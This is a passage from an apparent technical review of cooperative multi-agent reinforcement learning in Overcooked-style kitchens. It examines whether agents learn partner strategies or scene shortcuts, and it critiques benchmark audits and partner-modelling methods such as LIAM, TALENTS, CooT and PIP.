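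An earlier experiment has the same ambiguity. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, noticed that agents could fail when someone left irrelevant dishes on the counters. They started training episodes from states that had occurred in games between people, then tested the agents in hand-made situations with an obvious correct response. In some tests, the correct response was the same for any partner, such as picking up a soup left on a counter. In others, it depended on the partner, such as taking over the work of a partner who had stopped moving.

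Varying the starting states improved results on both kinds of test, even though the training partners stayed the same. The new states may have broken some misleading links between the scene and the partner's behaviour. Or the tests with unusual partners may also have put the agents in unusual situations, which the agents had become better at handling. The agents' average reward with a separate set of simulated partners stayed level or fell, so that measure alone would not have shown the improvement.

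Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) went further and varied the whole task in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained agents with a single partner on a huge range of computer-generated coordination problems, and these agents worked better with real people than agents trained with competing methods. Evidently an agent does not need many training partners to learn to work with new ones. But this training removes shortcuts as well as unfamiliar situations, because a feature that accompanies the right move in one task often won't in the next.

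The experiment by Gessler and colleagues is also limited because the agents in the original kitchens had no memory. They could only learn better responses to the current frame, so they could not have replaced a shortcut with a rule based on the partner's last few steps.

### An experiment that would separate them

An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to keep every situation familiar and change only which feature goes with which partner strategy. The ring kitchen would suit this well. The experimenter would write four types of partner program, clockwise and counter-clockwise, each with and without a dish on the top counter. Every agent would have memory and train with all four types. Half of its episodes would have a dish, and half would have a clockwise partner.

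The agents would differ only in how often the dish correctly indicates the partner's direction, where a dish indicates clockwise and no dish indicates counter-clockwise. This cue would be correct in 90% of episodes for a "linked" group and 50% for an "unlinked" group. Both groups would then meet new partners for whom the link is reversed, so that the cue is correct in only 10% of episodes.

An agent that follows only the dish would choose the right direction 90% of the time in linked training and 10% of the time in the test. An agent that watches the partner's steps would do equally well in training and in the test. If only coverage mattered, the two groups would do equally well in the test, because both would have seen every combination. Clashing conventions should also affect both groups about equally, since the partners' habits are the same for both. An agent that lacked skill would already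 do poorly with its training partners.

The linked group would meet each of the two rare combinations in 5% of its episodes and the unlinked group in 25%, so the linked group should train five times as long to get the same practice with them. The link also has to be imperfect, because at 100%, a dish with a counter-clockwise partner would be both an unfamiliar situation and a broken link, and either could again explain a failure. But every exception gives the agent a reason to learn the true rule, so it would be best to try several link strengths, such as 90%, 99% and 99.9%.

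The experimenter should also record which way the agent walks. An agent that stands still may be in an unfamiliar situation, or it may be waiting for something its old partners always did, like the agents that waited at the top pot. An agent that repeatedly walks the way the dish indicates, against the partner's visible movement, is much more likely to be using a shortcut. The formatting-cue test in *Spurious Tool Use* works the same way for a single agent.

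No one seems to have published this experiment for a fixed team in a kitchen. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes a related test in Overcooked, which replaces the partner halfway through an episode with one whose strengths are reversed. The swap changes the partner, but not the link between a feature of the scene and the partner's strategy.

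### The closest existing test

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) came closest, using a game about choosing partners. Six players cross a river in two-seat boats to reach apples, in a series of two or eight races. Some players ("cooperators") row well with a partner, while others ("defectors") flail and slow the boat down. Each player is purple or teal and wears a badge that identifies it for the rest of the episode.

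The researchers trained other agents to row in one style or the other, then froze their policies. Each learning agent trained with a community of 20 of these players. Every community had ten cooperators and ten defectors, and half of its players were purple and half teal. The 11 communities differed only in how strongly colour correlated with rowing style, and nine of them contained all four combinations of colour and style. The researchers then tested the learning agents with new players whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

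An index measured how strongly each agent chose partners by colour rather than by rowing style. An agent that chose only by colour would score between about 28 and 48, and one that chose at random would score between −10 and 10.

| Agent | First of two races | Last of two races | First of eight races | Last of eight races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 17.8 | 21.4 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 17.8 | 14.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

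Before the first race, colour is the only clue, so using it makes sense. The last race is the most revealing, because by then an agent could have watched the others row and remembered their badges. Agents with memory relied less on colour by that point, but none of the designs learned to ignore it reliably. Agents from the most biased communities often chose by colour about as strongly as the game allowed.

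Reliance on colour also rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the link in training. If unseen combinations had been the only cause, this reliance should have appeared only in the two communities where some combinations were missing. The steady rise is therefore good evidence for a shortcut, although agents in the more biased communities also had less practice with the rarer combinations.

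The result may not carry over directly to a kitchen, because a cook, unlike the rowers, doesn't choose its partner. A cook also sees its partner's behaviour from the first step, so it may have less reason to rely on a substitute for that behaviour.

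## Do the standard tests require reading the partner at all?

The original Overcooked does not require reading the partner when the partner is familiar. A standard game always starts from the same arrangement and nothing in it happens at random, so two cooks who have trained together could in principle earn the top score by each following a memorised list of moves. Gessler and colleagues point out that in any cooperative game whose starting state and rules contain no randomness, at least one optimal team needs to know only the time step and which player is which.

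Trained agents may watch each other even when the game doesn't require it. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined what information agents use in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. A Dec-POMDP is a cooperative game in which each agent acts on its own partial view of the state. To play perfectly, an agent generally has to use the past to work out what it can't see, including what its teammates are likely to do.

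The team already had reason to doubt that the benchmarks require reading the partner. In the 2025 paper that introduced the Prediction Game, Tessera and colleagues found that agents did about as well without memory as with it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In MaBrax, where several agents each control part of a robot's body, even blind agents earned some reward.

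### What the audit measured

The audit used two common training methods, IPPO, in which each agent learns to predict reward from its own view, and MAPPO, in which it learns to do so from everyone's. The researchers trained agents with and without memory, ten times per setup, and computed these measures, among others, on the trained teams.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from memory | $J(\pi_{\text{RNN}})-J(\pi_{\text{FF}})$ | How much more reward agents earn with memory than without |
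| Dependence on history | $I(H_t^i;A_t^i\mid O_t^i)$ | How much an agent's past reveals about its action, beyond its current view |
| Private information flow | $I(K_t^i;A_t^j\mid K_t^j)$ | How much one agent's view and past reveal about a teammate's action, beyond the teammate's own view and past |
| Same-step coupling | $I(A_t^i;A_t^j\mid O_t^i,O_t^j)$ | How much two simultaneous actions reveal about each other, beyond what both agents currently see |
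| Directed influence | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau_{t-1}^i;A_t^j\mid\tau_{t-1}^j)$ | How much one agent's past reveals about a teammate's next action, beyond the teammate's own past |

Here $O_t^i$ is what agent $i$ sees at step $t$, $A_t^i$ is its action, $H_t^i$ is its memory (or a window of recent observations if it has no memory), $\tau_{t-1}^i$ is its record of observations and actions up to the previous step, and $K_t^i$ is that record plus $O_t^i$. The vertical bar means "given", so $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is how much learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ when $Z$ is already known. The researchers divided each of the four information measures by the remaining uncertainty about the action, which gives a share between 0 and 1.

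A cook in Coordination Ring that remembers which way its partner was walking may act differently in two identical frames, so its actions depend on history. Two cooks that count steps and swap places every tenth step show same-step coupling, because nothing in view explains their timing. If a cook turns around whenever its partner blocks the way, the partner's past helps predict the cook's next move, which is directed influence.

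Estimates of mutual information from limited data are usually above zero even when the variables are unrelated. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each episode and recomputed the measures. Shuffling preserves how often an agent takes each action but destroys any link to what it saw or what its teammates did. An information measure counted as present if its value on the real data exceeded the average on the shuffled data, for any agent under any training setup. Memory counted as useful only if it raised returns by a statistically significant amount and the agents' dependence on history also exceeded its level in the shuffled data.

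### What it found

Each cell gives the number of scenarios that passed. MPE is a set of small games in which agents steer dots to landmarks or guide each other there, and SMAX is a combat game modelled on StarCraft.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raises returns | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
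| SMAX, newer maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory raised returns in 16 of the 37 scenarios, although the agents' actions appeared to depend on history in all 37. Memory helped in none of the five original Overcooked layouts. Same-step coupling appeared in all five but directed influence in only two, and Tessera and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of rigid conventions about who stands where. Directed influence appeared in all 11 OvercookedV2 scenarios, which they attribute to the new version hiding information from one of the cooks.

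Agents in the original game do use what they see in the kitchen, and their current view accounted for roughly three quarters of the uncertainty about their actions. According to the audit, they seldom needed information beyond that view.

### How far to trust the measures

The memory result is the most reliable because it compares scores. But in the original Overcooked, agents with memory often scored lower than those without, by a median of 36 points in Counter Circuit, 40 in Coordination Ring and 220 (11 soups) in Asymmetric Advantages. A network with memory can in principle learn to ignore it, so a loss that large suggests that training went badly. The audit shows that agents can do well in these layouts without memory, but not how much memory would help a well-trained agent.

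The information measures are less reliable. A memoryless network picks its action from the current view alone, so given that view, its true dependence on history is zero. Yet the audit's estimates for memoryless agents in the original Overcooked range from 0.10 to 0.17, and in four of the five layouts they are higher than the estimates for agents with memory. The estimator probably doesn't fully account for the current view, which closely resembles the recent past. The shuffled data can't correct for this, because shuffling also breaks the link between view and action.

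The same problem affects same-step coupling. Two memoryless agents that draw their actions independently have a true coupling of zero, but their estimated coupling in the original layouts is 0.01 to 0.02. The agents with memory score no higher, so their scores are weak evidence for rigid conventions.

An agent can act only on its own observations, its memory and chance, so private information flow should be zero for every team in the audit. The rise from one in five layouts to nine in 11 must therefore reflect something looser than private information flow, perhaps an ordinary correlation between what one cook knows and what the other does. The rise still fits the design of OvercookedV2, where one cook has to act on what the other knows.

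Directed influence avoids this flaw by definition, because its formula leaves out the teammate's current view, through which a partner's last move can affect the teammate's next one. The count of passes exaggerates the contrast between the two games, though, because OvercookedV2 had four training setups in which to pass and the original game had two. OvercookedV2's 11 scenarios also include the five original layouts, all of which passed in the new version. The sizes of the estimates are more informative. With only the two setups that both games share, the highest estimate for each layout is between 0.03 and 0.08 in the original game, and between 0.09 and 0.13 in the six new kitchens with a hidden recipe. So hiding the recipe probably makes cooks respond more to each other.

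Tessera and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The measures describe the policies that these training methods produced, and a stronger method might behave differently in the same scenario. The measures also show statistical dependence, not causation, which matters for shortcuts. If an agent in the ring kitchen follows the dish, the past behavior of the partner who put it there helps predict the agent's move. Directed influence is then positive, even though the agent ignores which way its partner is walking.

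All the teams in the audit had also trained together, so they could have settled on a code before the test began. In the Test-Time kitchens, strangers need memory to work out a code, but memory brought the audited teams no significant gain. Memory might still be essential with a new partner, and the audit would not detect it.

### Methods tested only on the original game

Researchers still test methods for modelling partners on the original Overcooked. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a method that predicts the partner's intentions and uses them to select an agent from a pool. Its tests use seven onion-soup layouts and partners trained with different reward functions. One baseline picks an agent from the pool at random. Beating that baseline does not show that reading the partner helps, because one agent in the pool may be the best choice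 in a given layout whoever the partner is. A fairer baseline would always use the agent that does best on average.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) presents TALENTS, a method that infers the partner's strategy and adapts to it. In the Forced Coordination layout, a simpler agent that had learned the best response to a whole population of partners did better than TALENTS. The paper suggests that the layout's rigid division of labour was the reason. This is plausible, since there is little to infer about a partner who can only do one job.

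The same paper includes a test that does call for reading the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner partway through an episode, a version of TALENTS that did not update its beliefs lost a good deal of reward in the second half. So partner modelling can increase reward in a version of the original game, at least when the partner changes without warning.

A higher score on the standard layouts is much weaker evidence. The improvement could come from better state coverage, which raised cross-play scores on those layouts without any model of the partner. A convincing test would include a memoryless agent trained with the same partners, and scenes in which the right move depends on what the partner is about to do. OvercookedV2 has more of these scenes.

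### High scores without cooperation

Reward has a further weakness as a measure of teamwork, because in many kitchens one good cook can earn it alone. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, set out to measure cooperation directly. They describe each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it, a scheme called STRIPS that comes from research on automated planning. Two actions are interdependent if one player's action makes the other's possible:

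$$\text{add}(a_j^{t_0})\subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k}),\qquad i\neq j$$

Here $\text{add}$ is the set of facts that player $j$'s action makes true at time $t_0$, and $\text{pre}$ is the set of facts that must hold for player $i$'s action $k$ steps later. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. This pair of actions counts as "constructive" if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks weren't just passing it back and forth. In Overcooked, this amounts to counting useful hand-offs.

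In a 2025 preprint, Biswas, Palod and colleagues tested four methods (COLE, MEP, HSP and fictitious co-play), all of which train an agent with a varied population of partners. They used two layouts: Forced Coordination, where the cooks must cooperate, and Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone. The partners were a scripted cook, copies of the agent, models of human players, and people. They recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Each participant played a practice round and then 16 rounds, each with a different AI partner.

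COLE and HSP both scored 120 points in Counter Circuit when each played with a copy of itself, even though COLE made 10.2 useful hand-offs and HSP only 1.8. The next table shows the averages from games with people. "Ignored" is the share of the person's offers, such as an onion left on the counter, that the agent did not take up.

| Method | Counter Circuit: score | Useful hand-offs | Ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Useful hand-offs | Ignored |
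|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Score and useful hand-offs correlated strongly in Forced Coordination (0.81) but weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reasonable stand-in for cooperation only where the task requires cooperation.

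The strong correlation is almost automatic, because every soup in Forced Coordination requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter, or four hand-offs per 20 points. Converting the average scores at that rate gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1 hand-offs, almost exactly what the researchers counted. The new measure is practically the score in other units in that layout, and it adds information only in Counter Circuit.

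The test with the scripted cook is more informative, because that cook kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to use. MEP ignored 76% of these onions and COLE 89%, while HSP and fictitious co-play ignored all of them. If COLE had fully played its part, the pair would have made about 4.4 useful hand-offs, but they made 0.6. But HSP and fictitious co-play also scored zero, so their failure did show up in the reward.

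A low count of hand-offs doesn't prove that an agent failed to read its partner, because two cooks who divide the kitchen and stay out of each other's way may be watching each other closely. An onion left on a counter also isn't always meant for the partner, since people sometimes put things down just to free their hands.

Biswas and colleagues also used hand-offs as a training signal, adding 0.3 times a reward for constructive interdependence to the usual task reward. Over 5 million steps, agents trained with three of the methods learned to make more useful hand-offs, while their task scores stayed about the same. This might make them better partners, but it wouldn't necessarily teach them to read a partner's strategy, because an agent can collect the extra reward by using any onion it finds on the counter, whatever its partner plans to do next.

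## How can a representation be made to depend on the partner?

Most attempts to make an agent's behaviour depend on its partner use an encoder, a network that turns what the agent has seen so far into a short list of numbers, the code $z$. The policy takes $z$ as input alongside the current view. With reward alone, the encoder may learn little about the partner, as the blind agents in the Prediction Game showed, so researchers usually add another training signal, such as predicting what the partner does.

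An encoder can often make good predictions without learning the partner's strategy. If the joint state is enough to predict the partner's next move, a representation that stores facts about the state will do about as well as one that stores the strategy.

### When the state gives away the next move

Suppose half the partners in the ring kitchen walk clockwise and half counter-clockwise, and consider only two states. In one, the partner stands at a pot holding an onion. In the other, it has just picked up an onion at the dispenser and is about to set off.

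| Partner | At the pot | At the dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | Puts the onion in | Walks clockwise |
| Counter-clockwise | Puts the onion in | Walks counter-clockwise |

If 90% of the recorded steps are at the pot and 10% at the dispenser, a network that uses only the partner's position can predict every move at the pot and half the moves at the dispenser. It is then 95% accurate without representing anything about strategy.

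Mutual information gives the same picture. Write $A$ for the partner's move, $S$ for the state and $C$ for the partner's direction. State and direction together determine the move, so the uncertainty about it splits into two parts:

$$H(A)=I(A;S)+I(A;C\mid S)$$

Here the total is about 0.57 bits per step, of which the state accounts for 0.47 and the direction for 0.10. A network can therefore remove more than four fifths of the uncertainty without distinguishing between kinds of partner.

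We now add back the dish, which during training lies on the top counter exactly when the partner walks clockwise. A network that gets the dish's position as input can predict the moves at the dispenser too, and $I(A;C\mid S)$ falls to zero. The next table gives the accuracy of three possible codes, first with the training partners and then with new partners who leave dishes at random.

| What the code stores | Training partners | New partners, all steps | New partners, at the dispenser |
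|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's position | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| The position and the dish | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| The position and the direction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An encoder can therefore solve action prediction with a shortcut, just as a policy can earn reward with one. The code that stores the dish predicts perfectly in training, but no better than chance at the one moment when the learning agent needs the prediction. Even a test with new partners could miss the problem, because an average accuracy of 95% would hide the failure at that moment.

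State information also helps real predictors a lot. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) studied agents that collaborate in a simulated physical world and try to predict each other's next action. Their predictions improved when they could see the partner's state, and also when they shared a record of where objects were, though neither source included plans or intentions. One explanation it offers is that an agent with the same information as its partner can predict the partner's action by asking what it would do itself. That requires no record of the partner's strategy, and it should work worst with partners who act differently from the agent.

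This only partly supports the argument, because the partner's state could include what it was doing, such as picking up an apple, which is already behaviour. The extra information helped much more in predicting the kind of action than in predicting which object the partner would use, but conventions in a kitchen are often about the object, such as which pot to fill or which counter to pass things over.

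### What the decoder sees

An early and influential design gets its training signal from reconstruction. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM). Its encoder reads the agent's own observations and past actions. A second network, the decoder, gets only the code and has to reconstruct what the partner sees and does at that moment. With $o_t^p$ for the partner's observation, $a_t^p$ for its action and hats for the decoder's outputs, the loss over an episode of $T$ steps is

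$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big\|\hat{o}^p(z_t)-o_t^p\big\|^2-\log\hat{\pi}^p(a_t^p\mid z_t)\Big]$$

The first term of the loss grows with the error in the decoder's prediction of the partner's observation, and the second grows as the decoder assigns a lower probability to the partner's actual action. Training requires the partner's observations and actions from the episode. At test time, the agent drops the decoder and needs only its own observations and actions.

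LIAM's clearest success came in a game where two agents must each walk to the landmark of their own colour, but each agent can see only the other's colour. They can send messages, but different partners use different messages for the same colour. After ten steps, the decoder could recover the agent's own colour and the partner's action from the code with more than 90% accuracy. In this game and two others, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent with access to the partner's full record than to those of an agent with ordinary memory. However, the test partners were the same ten policies used in training, so the experiment does not show how LIAM would perform with new partners.

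The agent's colour is also a fact about the state. To work it out, the agent probably has to learn something about what this partner's messages mean, and codes from games with the same partner tended to cluster. But the loss does not reward encoding strategy over encoding state, and the code has to include state because the decoder cannot rebuild the partner's view without it.

Papoudakis and colleagues considered also giving the decoder the partner's previous observation, but rejected this because the decoder could get the colour from it and the code would no longer need to contain it. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, extended the same kind of loss to teams with several unfamiliar teammates. They too wanted the code to identify the teammates' state as well as their behaviour.

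Removing the decoder does not solve the problem. Papoudakis and colleagues also trained an encoder to match the agent's record of an episode with the partner's record of the same episode, rather than with records of other episodes. In a foraging game, both records could show the partner's location, which was enough to find the match. The researchers think the code came to store little else, which would explain why this version earned less than LIAM.

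*Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes keeping information about the teammate separate from information about the environment, but has no experimental results yet. It builds on world models, networks that learn to predict what happens next so that an agent can practise in imagined episodes. It splits the model's hidden state into an environment part, which must reconstruct what the agent sees, and a teammate part, which must predict the teammate's next action. At test time, the agent would update the teammate part by watching the teammate's actions, and practise with imagined versions of that teammate.

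The split does not guarantee that the teammate part will contain only strategy. Training requires that part to predict the next action by itself, so it must also record facts about the state, such as whether the partner in the ring kitchen is at the pot or the dispenser. The loss has a second term, but it only keeps the teammate part consistent from one step to the next.

Letting the action decoder see the environment part as well, and penalising any mutual information between the two parts, could keep the partner's position out of the teammate part. But the penalty can't remove the dish without also removing the direction, because the two are the same bit of information during training. No change to the loss can separate them until some partner breaks the link between them.

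### Learning the strategies first

TALENTS, the strategy-inference method that did poorly in Forced Coordination, gives its decoder the current observation. As *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) explains, it first trains a variational autoencoder on 500 to 700 recorded games between existing agents. This kind of network produces a range of plausible codes for each input and pays a penalty when the range strays from a fixed standard distribution. Training maximises

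$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\big[\log p(a_{t:t+50}\mid z,o_t)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a player's last 50 steps, and $a_{t:t+50}$ is the same player's actions over the next 50. The decoder $p$ takes the code $z$ and the current observation $o_t$ as input. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ is from the standard distribution $p(z)$, and $\beta$ weights this penalty.

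This design has two advantages over LIAM's. First, the decoder can see where the partner stands, so the code doesn't need to store that position. Second, a player's strategy usually affects its next 50 actions more than it affects the next action alone. In the ring, for example, clockwise and counter-clockwise partners act alike at the pot but soon walk in different directions.

The dish is also a problem for TALENTS, but here the risk is that the code contains no strategy, rather than being full of state as in LIAM. The decoder receives the dish as input and can infer the direction from it, so the code doesn't have to store the direction either. Because the KL term penalizes every stored bit, training favors leaving the direction out.

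TALENTS next groups the codes into clusters and treats each cluster as a strategy. In each training episode, it picks a cluster, draws a code from it and uses the decoder to play the partner. The learning agent receives the cluster's identity, and a learned adjustment for that cluster changes the probabilities of the agent's actions. The agent therefore has a reliable alternative to cues such as the dish, although nothing forces it to use it.

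With a real partner, the agent has to find the right cluster itself. It gives each of the $K$ clusters a weight $w_c$ and lets each one predict the partner's next action. When it sees what the partner actually did, it updates the weights:

$$\tilde{w}_c\propto w_c\;p(a_t^p\mid z_c,o_t)^{\eta},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The agent plays the best response to the cluster with the most weight. Clusters gain weight when they predict well, and every cluster then gets back a small share of the weight so that the agent can switch if the partner changes strategy. This weighting procedure, called fixed share, has a mathematical limit on its regret, which is how much worse its predictions are than those of the best sequence of clusters in hindsight.

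Action prediction is more useful here because only the differences between clusters matter. If all the clusters predict that the partner will put its onion in the pot, that move leaves their order unchanged, and the choice between them depends on what happens at the dispenser. However, the agent forgets quickly. With the published setting of $\alpha=0.4$, every uninformative step shrinks the gaps between the weights by 40%, so a little misleading evidence later can change which cluster ranks first. The method also requires access to the partner's actions, and it can only choose among strategies like those in its recorded games.

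The next table shows average scores with 12 unfamiliar partners in a harder version of Overcooked that has two recipes and time limits on orders. GAMMA also trains with partners generated by an autoencoder, but its agent doesn't receive a strategy label. The last column gives scores for an agent trained directly with the whole population.

| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained with the whole population |
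|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

These agents all trained with partners that had varied preferences, such as liking or avoiding washing plates. In the Ring layout, an agent without a strategy label did practically as well as TALENTS, but it did much worse when trained with two other partner populations. A good choice of training partners can therefore sometimes replace strategy inference.

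Comparing different numbers of clusters tests the code more directly. With one cluster, the agent has nothing to infer, and it scored 651. With 11 clusters, the number selected using a standard measure of clustering quality, it scored 866. This is the best evidence that telling strategies apart helps, but the number of clusters also changes which partners the decoder generates for training. More clusters did not always help either, since agents with 4 and 16 clusters scored 620 and 649, no better than with one.

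In a study with 119 participants, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. This result supports the method as a whole but does not show how much of the gain came from the inferred strategies.

### Reading whole past games

A short code may lose the details that distinguish one partner from another. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate code and instead feeds up to five complete past games with the same partner into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer's weights stay fixed at test time, so it adapts only through this input.

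The training data come from 36 partners, most with their own hidden preferences, and for each partner a "best response" policy trained to work with it. The transformer gets a record $C$ of games between one such pair, plus a separate state $s$. It has to predict what the best response would do in that state, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(\hat{a}\mid s,C)$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the best response's action. The target is thus the learning agent's own next move, and the transformer never has to predict the partner's. At test time, it needs only the current game and the record of earlier ones. It starts with an empty record and adds each game as it ends.

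Wang and colleagues draw the state $s$ independently of the record, so the transformer can't simply continue a game it has just read. This could also break the link between the dish and the direction, depending on where the states come from. If they come from games with all the partners, a scene with a dish will sometimes be paired with a record of a counter-clockwise partner, and only the record then gives the right answer. If they come only from games with the partner in the record, the link remains. The main description of the method suggests that the states come from games with all the partners, but the appendix doesn't make this clear.

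Even with the wider draw, the transformer could take another shortcut. The record contains the moves of the policy it has to imitate, so it could copy what that policy did in a similar scene and ignore the partner. With a new partner, the record contains the transformer's own earlier moves instead, and copying those would only repeat its mistakes.

The results suggest that CooT does more than copy. Its scores rose over the first 15 games with a new partner, and it recovered from a sudden change of partner within one to six games. Shuffling all the steps in the record lowered its average score in Coordination Ring from 37 to 29, but shuffling blocks of 20 steps did not lower it. Scores vary a lot between training runs, but the shuffling results are what one would expect if the transformer was using short sequences of behaviour as well as the objects in the scene.

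How much a record of the partner helps depends heavily on the kitchen. In the next table, a score of 1 means the agent earned as much reward as a best response trained for that partner. Two of the agents imitate the best responses in the training data. One uses only the current state, and the other also has memory of the current game. HSP, one of the population-based methods that Biswas and colleagues tested, also has memory here.

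| Layout | Imitation, current state | Imitation, current game | HSP | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bothway Coordination | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In Bothway Coordination, where the cooks work in separate areas, the current state alone is almost enough to do well, so CooT's score of 0.96 there is very weak evidence about whether it adapts to its partner. Past games seem to matter a great deal in the ring with several recipes, where the agent that sees only the current state scores 0.10 and CooT scores 0.50. They seem to matter to an intermediate degree in the ordinary ring, where HSP does as well as CooT without any record of earlier games.

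Even in the ordinary ring, half of the 36 participants chose CooT as their favourite partner. It averaged 63.5 points with them, compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, MEP. Participants rated CooT's ability to adapt at 3.1 and MEP's at 2.9, although MEP keeps nothing from one game to the next. People's impressions may therefore be a poor guide to whether an agent is adapting to them.

### When the partner is out of sight

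TALENTS depends on observations of the partner's actions, which are unavailable when the partner is out of view. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PIP and tests it mainly in Burrito-PO, a cooking game in which each player sees only a 7-by-7 window around itself.

PIP begins with two autoencoders. The "teacher" sees everything that either player can see, while the "student" sees only the view of the player whose behaviour it encodes. The student learns to reproduce that player's actions and also to match the teacher's code:

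$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,q_{\text{student}}\big)$$

This process, called distillation, is meant to preserve differences between partners that a narrow view would hide. The student's codes separated unfamiliar partners better than the codes of an autoencoder trained without a teacher. But the teacher's extra information is mostly about the state, and the loss trains the student to reproduce whatever the teacher encoded, whether or not it concerns strategy.

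The student's decoder only generates the learning agent's training partners. In play, the agent never uses this code and instead bases its decisions on a separate belief network, which predicts from the agent's own history where the partner is and what it will do. Training this network requires the partner's true positions and actions, but at test time it needs only the agent's own view.

Yang and colleagues hid the channel that shows which way the agents are facing, because the belief network could use it as a shortcut instead of relying on the history. This works for cues the researchers have thought of, but others, such as the dish on the counter, would remain visible.

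The belief network predicts the partner's actions over two periods, the next nine steps and everything after that. The target for the longer period is only the mix of actions, with nearer ones counting for more. It ignores their order, so it captures less about strategy than the longer period might suggest. Over a full lap of the ring, for example, a clockwise partner and a counter-clockwise one move up, down, left and right equally often, so the target would barely distinguish them.

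In the Open layout with unfamiliar partners, GAMMA scored 163. Replacing its training partners with those from the distilled student raised the score to 182. Adding predictions of the partner's actions raised it to 211, and adding predictions of its location instead raised it to 213, so predicting this part of the state helped about as much as predicting actions. PIP, the complete system, uses both predictions and scored 249.

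PIP still scored higher than GAMMA, 256 to 143, when the agents were trained and tested with a full view of the kitchen. PIP could always see its partner there, so some of its advantage must come from something other than locating a hidden partner, perhaps from anticipating the partner or from the way the predictions shape training.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding a prediction task to GAMMA. They trained the network behind its policy to predict the partner's current action and future locations, and the score fell from 163 to 89. PIP keeps its belief network separate so that training on the reward cannot change it, and it also uses different action targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the drop. It does show that learning to predict a partner can make an agent worse at working with that partner.

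## How does partner-aware skill discovery try to remove the shortcut?

Ahmad and colleagues' partner-aware skill discovery (PASD) changes the reward instead of training a network to predict the partner. The agent earns points for soup, plus a bonus when its skills stay recognisable from one partner to the next.

### Why recognisable skills can be useless

PASD is meant to improve on a method for single agents that Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, call DIAYN. It trains an agent with no task reward at all. At the start of each episode, the method draws a skill $z$ at random, and the agent acts on it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, looks at one state at a time and guesses the skill. The agent's reward at each step is

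$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. With six equally likely skills, the reward is 0 when the discriminator can only guess, and $\log_2 6\approx 2.58$ when it is certain and right.

Maximising this reward raises a lower bound on the mutual information between state and skill, $I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)$. The number of skills fixes $H(Z)$, and $H(Z\mid S)$ cannot be negative, so six skills can yield at most about 2.58 bits. Ahmad and colleagues base their argument on this limit. A kitchen has far more joint states than the agent has skills, so the agent can reach the maximum in many ways, most of them unrelated to cooperation.

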